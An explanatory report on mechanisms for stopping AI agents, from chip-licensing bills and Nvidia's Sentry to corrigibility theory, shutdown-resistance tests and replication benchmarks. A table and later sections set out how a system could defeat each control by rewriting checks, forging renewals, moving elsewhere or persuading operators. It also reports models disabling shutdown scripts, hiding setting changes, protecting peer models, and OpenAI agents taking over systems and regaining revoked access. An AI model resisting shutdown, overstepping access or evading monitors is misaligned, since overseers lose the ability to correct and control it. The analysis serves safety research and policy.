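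A regulator could combine this check with licensing by refusing to renew the license of any chip that had moved, but the bill's sponsors have avoided that step. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes a clause ensuring that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version he offered in June for the annual defense bill, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs hardware changes. The amendment does not cover chips inside the United States.

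The wording is weaker than a ban because it says that the new law does not direct the department to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. To require one, the department would have to find authority in another law, as Commerce did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the text had changed little in negotiation but was not yet public. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

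Nvidia has meanwhile moved toward tracking its chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports where data center chips are running and covers more than 100,000 of them. The software was originally optional, but Nvidia will now require it for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software was designed only to monitor. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could detect a chip in a forbidden country but would have no technical means to turn it off.

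### Nvidia Sentry

In September 2026, Nvidia announced Sentry, which headlines called a kill switch. It stops individual AI agents and belongs to whoever runs the data center.

Nvidia's Sentry works with OpenShell, free software that isolates each agent and controls which files, networks, tools and credentials it can use. By default an agent can use none of them. Sentry adds a second check on a different processor, the BlueField-4, which handles the server's data traffic. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the replies to them, verifies the agent's identity and controls its access to data and services. Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its environment.

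Separating the control from the main server is useful because an agent that escaped its environment and took over that server would still face a check on hardware it did not control. In July, OpenAI's agents took over the package store that was supposed to contain them. A control outside the compromised machine might have limited what they did next, if it had recognized the misconduct. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that Sentry depends on the rules the operator sets and on its ability to identify a violation.

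Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* accurately describes Sentry as a safety net and not a universal off-switch. Sentry is separate from the AI chip and does not make the chip need a license to compute. The operator writes the rules, so a regulator or a model's developer cannot use Sentry to stop an agent that the operator wants to keep running. Nvidia objected in 2025 to controls that the owner does not hold, so selling Sentry is consistent with that objection.

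Sentry also needs a BlueField-4, which NVIDIA says is in every computing and storage system of its Vera Rubin generation. Operators of older servers without one can still use OpenShell, but only as software.

### Old chips and shared chips

The AI chips already in data centers have no security blocks, and nobody can add these circuits to a finished chip. A firmware update could make some of them require a license, if the manufacturer wrote it and the owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval, which would persuade ordinary companies but not smugglers.

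New chips would overtake the old ones fairly quickly in total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required a license, unlicensed chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40. But until the old chips wore out, people could in principle still use them for anything they could do with them when licensing began. Manufacturers that never adopted licensing would add to the supply of unlicensed chips.

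A license is also a crude way to stop a single agent. The wholesaler's harness runs on an ordinary server, which would need no AI license, and the chips that run its hosted model also serve many other customers. If those chips' licenses lapsed, all those customers would lose the model, but the harness could still switch to another provider.

Petrie suggests that later blocks could accept licenses for particular models or approved kinds of work. A regulator could then withdraw the license for one dangerous model and let the chip run others. But thousands of agents may use the same model at once, and the regulator could not use the model's license to stop one agent without stopping the rest.

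## How a capable, self-modifying system could defeat each mechanism

In most of the earlier cases, the ones who got around a control were people, such as the railway staff who reinstalled an old copy of Flash. Only in the Hugging Face incident did AI agents do it themselves. A system that set out to keep itself running could:

- change the check so that it no longer stops anything;
- block the signal that would stop it;
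- obtain false renewals, meaning permission that the owner did not intend to give;
- move to a machine or service that has no check;
- persuade people not to use the mechanism.

The table lists what the system would need for each route, or whom it would have to persuade.

| Mechanism | Change the check | Block the signal | Obtain false renewals | Move elsewhere | Persuade people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
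| Check in the agent's own program | Write access to the program | Control of its connection, if the check fails open | The owner's signing key, or any reply at all if replies are unsigned | A machine that will run an edited copy | The owner |
| Hosted model's gateway | Control of the provider's servers | Control of the provider's internal systems | Another account with the provider | Another provider, or the weights and machines to run them | The provider and its cloud partners |
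| Revoked credentials | Control of the service that checks them | A way to delay news of the revocation | Another valid credential | Another service that does the same job | Whoever can revoke them |
| Expiring tokens | Control of the service or its clock | Does not help, because the token expires anyway | A refresh token or the issuer's signing key | Another service that does the same job | Whoever approves renewals |
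| Encrypted model with a remote key | A flaw in the loader or the protected hardware | Does not help once permission has to be renewed | A forged attestation | The decrypted weights | The developer |
| Licensed chip | Physical access to the chip, or a flaw in its design | Does not help, because the license runs out | The authorizer's signing key | Unlicensed chips | The authorizer |

### Checks that the agent can rewrite

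An agent might modify its harness or its model's weights. The harness is an ordinary program, so an agent with permission to write to its files can edit it. Changing the weights is much harder, because the agent needs a copy of them and enough computing power to retrain the model. An agent that uses a hosted model can rewrite only its harness.

An agent that can delete the checks inside its harness can defeat them without forging a signature, however strong their cryptography is.

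The owner can prevent such edits by storing the harness where the agent cannot write. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) doubted that such barriers would hold against a truly intelligent machine, which would treat them as problems to solve. It might build other agents to run the changed program, or add a new layer of software on top of code it could not change. The original program would still contain its check, so an owner who inspected only that program might notice nothing wrong.

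A developer could instead train the model to obey a stop message, which puts the check in the weights. An agent that can edit only its harness can't alter this check, but people who have the weights can. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloadable model's trained refusal to help with harmful requests. Training to obey a stop message may be just as easy to remove.

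### Checks on other machines

Rewriting the harness does not affect a check that another machine performs. To defeat such a check, the agent needs further access, and how hard that is to get varies widely.

When a provider's gateway refuses an agent's requests, the agent would have to take over the provider's servers to change the decision. Switching to another provider is far easier. Dangerous behavior that came from the agent's instructions or from notes it wrote for itself may well continue under the new model, but behavior that came from the old model's training may not. OpenAI's research model, for example, was unusually persistent because the company had trained it to be.

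Agents inside an AI company are much closer to the controls than customers' agents are. In July, OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to the tool that monitored them.

If the wholesaler's bank cancels an agent's credential, the agent can regain access by getting another one or by finding a request that the bank accepts without a credential. OpenAI's agents regained access this way after revocation. Delaying news of a revocation can give the agent more time, but it doesn't help with an expired token, which the agent has to get renewed. If renewal depends on the day's payments staying below a limit, an agent that keeps the payment records could get its token renewed by underreporting the total, so the bank should supply that figure.

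The known attack on attestation required physical access to a server, which a program could get only by recruiting a person. An agent running on an encrypted model may have another route, because the model shares an enclave of protected memory with the loader that is supposed to erase it. If the agent could also run its tools in the enclave, it might reach the loader. A developer can avoid this by letting the model produce only text inside the enclave and running all its tools outside.

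Rewriting itself does not help a system get past a license check built into a chip's circuits. The system would need the authorizer's key, a flaw in the chip, or enough of the chips already in use that lack the check.

An agent's easiest way to defeat most of the mechanisms in the table is to move elsewhere, because no owner controls every place it might go. Jason Rebholz of the security firm Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal AI off switch was "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against agents run by others.

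### Persuading the person at the switch

A system needs no technical access to try to persuade an engineer not to pause it. In experiments described by the UK AI Security Institute, larger models were better at changing people's views on political issues in conversation. Training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, but also tended to make its claims less accurate. An engineer with written instructions to pause a system would probably be harder to sway than a volunteer discussing politics, but a false technical explanation might persuade the engineer even if an appeal for mercy would not.

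A system's users may argue against shutting it down, as they did for GPT-4o, so the system may not need to argue for itself. When a companion chatbot service went down, hourly posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the usual number. Many users described withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and restlessness.

### Why a system might resist

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. It uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

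His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would end its games, which is a very bad outcome by the standard of that goal, so the robot will act to prevent it even without fearing death or disliking its owner. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal that the robot could pursue for longer if it kept running.

The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, since a version that cared less about chess would play less of it. This makes self-modification risky for the robot too. It could gain a faster algorithm that helps in every future game, but a careless edit could change what it wants from then on. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

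The argument establishes an incentive to resist shutdown, but not the strength of that incentive. An agent that expects a replacement to finish its invoices loses very little when the owner stops it, and an agent with a job due at noon has no reason to keep running until evening. Resisting also takes effort and may alert the owner. The incentive is strongest for a system with open-ended goals that nobody else will pursue.

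### The price of a shutdown button

One response is to design the agent's goals so that it does not mind being stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to do this for an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it or cause someone else to;
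- create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goals.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down on request. Suppose it expects 100 points from its normal work, there is a 20% chance that the owner will press the button, and shutting down then earns *c* points. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2*c* = 80 + 0.2*c*.

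The agent could also spend 5 points' worth of effort on making sure nobody presses the button, which would leave it with 95. This is the better choice whenever *c* is below 75. If *c* is above 100, the agent does better by making sure the owner presses the button, and the surest way to do that may be to behave dangerously.

With a reward between 75 and 100, the agent neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. But this safe range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by interfering. If preventing the press loses it only one point, the range starts at 95. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown when the reward is too low and to seek it when the reward is too high.

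A fixed reward also goes out of date. If the agent's work starts going so well that it expects 200 points, a reward of 100 for shutting down is far too low. *Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. Let *N* be the value of an outcome by the agent's normal goals and *S* its value by the shutdown goals. If someone presses the button, the agent receives *S* plus a correction,

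*f* = E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed],

where E[ ] is the value the agent expects, given what it has done so far. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay even the smallest price to change the odds.

However, the agent also won't make even a small effort to keep the button working, because the correction fully compensates it for anything it would lose after a shutdown. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes a new program to handle customs forms, and making that program obey stop orders would take an extra minute. The agent would skip that step, and it would do the same when rewriting its own code. A self-modifying system could therefore lose its off-switch without any wish to survive, just as edited copies of WannaCry outlasted the original.

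Utility indifference also makes the agent behave as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. More generally, the agent has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news and to remove anything that would shut it down after good news.

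### Replies to the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a design meant to meet four of them, with an extension for the requirement about creating other agents.

Some philosophers have questioned the requirements instead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems that want to be shut down. If such a system worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to turn itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do.

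Soares and colleagues had warned that a system that could not reach its own shutdown button might manipulate people into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. The owner can end such a conflict immediately by shutting the system down, but that does not undo any harm the system has already done to get the owner's attention.

These proposals concern agents whose designers can specify the agent's values. Developers shape a language model's behavior through training and instructions, but nobody can yet write a chosen set of values into the weights and confirm that they are there. Even with a perfect solution to the mathematical problem, developers would still have to get a real model to follow it.

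For the same reason, current models may not have the stable goals that Omohundro's argument assumes. A language model may pursue one aim in one conversation and a different one in the next. Omohundro expects systems to become more consistent as they improve themselves, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But his prediction is about systems that already examine and rewrite themselves.

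### Tests of shutdown

Models have interfered with a shutdown in several experiments. All seven models in a University of California test acted to protect another model, according to Fortune (2026). *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants the right to self-defense"), a Bulgarian news report, describes a test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents tried to save a partner in 38.3% of cases.

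The newest results come from Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing that tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*), the model solved a series of math problems on a simulated computer and was warned that the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It disabled the shutdown program in 39% of trials, but disabled it in only 2.56% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

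A system firmly determined to survive would probably not allow shutdown so often just because one sentence was added. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the model was trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. This is still a problem for the owner, who may not have thought to include the sentence. A 2.56% failure rate is also high for anyone with many agents, since it would mean about 18 failures among 700.

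Fangcun also found that the model sometimes changed a computer's settings to get around a restriction and then restored them, so a later inspection might not have revealed the change. But The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. It may therefore behave better or worse in ordinary use.

Inc. Russia reports that during ordinary use at OpenAI, a model assisting a researcher read in the company's chat system that an update might shut down its instance. The model considered arranging for its own restart from outside but decided against it. Instead, it wrote handover notes and told the researcher about the expected interruption. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned behavior, but he thought such planning could make other incidents worse. The account comes only from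 OpenAI, and a single case is little evidence of how often a model would go through with such a restart.

### Tests of self-replication

To move elsewhere without human help, a system has to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark RepliBench has 20 tasks that measure the skills this would require, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

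These tests ran in a closed environment that simulated some outside services. The UK AI Security Institute treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. In the real world, a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

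The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate itself unprompted. Those results are more than a year old, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's production systems, so the installation and access steps are probably easier now than in 2025.

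### Stopping 700 agents

Suppose an owner sends a stop order to 700 agents, and each one stops with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%.

On average, seven keep running. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 700, the owner would need each agent to stop with probability

0.99^(1/700) ≈ 0.999986, or about 99.9986%.

That allows only one failure in about 70,000 attempts. If the seven survivors each copied themselves once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be 896 agents after a week.

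Copies of the same program do not fail independently, because a fault that lets one agent ignore the order may let the others ignore it too. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that all the agents stop and a 1% chance that none do. The average number left running is still seven, but the owner could probably track down seven agents one at a time, while 700 might overwhelm the people responding.

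Agents can also influence one another. *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that sabotage attempts became more frequent as more agents took part in the Stuttgart and Oxford test. An owner who tests agents one at a time could therefore overestimate the success rate for a group.

### Adding a second layer

A second way to stop each agent makes stopping all of them much more likely if the two ways fail independently. Suppose the owner also revokes every agent's credentials, and this also works 99% of the time. The chance that an agent escapes both measures is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance of stopping all 700 rises from 0.09% to about 93%, and a third independent measure with the same success rate would raise it to 99.93%.

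If half of each layer's failures have a cause that affects both layers, such as one administrator account that controls the stop order and the credentials, an agent escapes both about 0.5% of the time. That is 50 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two layers' failure rates, and only half the rate at which an agent would escape the first layer alone.

OpenAI had a weakness of this kind in July, when one break-in to its credential store threatened both access control and detection.

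Repeating the same check many times can be just as disappointing. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. It caught eight attacks every time and 20 never, so an average run caught between 23% and 47% of them. Even at 23%, only about three of the 40 would have escaped all ten runs if each run had been an independent chance to catch each attack. Twenty escaped because the monitoring had blind spots that further runs could not fix.

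A capable adversary is a greater threat than random faults because it can look for a shared weakness and wait until several protections are down. Layers are more likely to fail separately if they run on different machines, use different credentials and belong to different organizations. In the wholesaler's case, the bank, the cloud company and the model's provider each control a different switch. This is inconvenient in an emergency, but the agent would have to defeat each switch separately, and taking over the wholesaler's own server would give it control of none of them.

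### What escape would still require

A system that defeated every check on its own machine would still need another machine to run on. The owners of chips that can run a large model expect payment and may notice unfamiliar work. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face but never moved off OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could still stop them.

Each attempt to escape may also expose the system. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the system for good. The chance that it escapes before anyone stops it is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. Without monitoring, it could keep trying, and the chance that 700 independent attempts would all fail is only 0.09%. The same calculation explains why it is hard to stop 700 agents. But detection helps only if someone acts on it, which OpenAI's staff did not do on June 27.

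A dead-man switch gives the system less time to try to avoid shutdown than a kill signal does, because the system has to renew its permission each time it expires. It also has to persuade someone to approve each renewal, whereas with a kill signal it keeps running if the people responsible hesitate or are asleep.

If the system has a 99% chance of obtaining each hourly renewal, independently of the others, it has only a 0.09% chance of lasting 700 hours, or about 29 days. If it stole the signing key, it could sign its own renewals until the issuer replaced the key.
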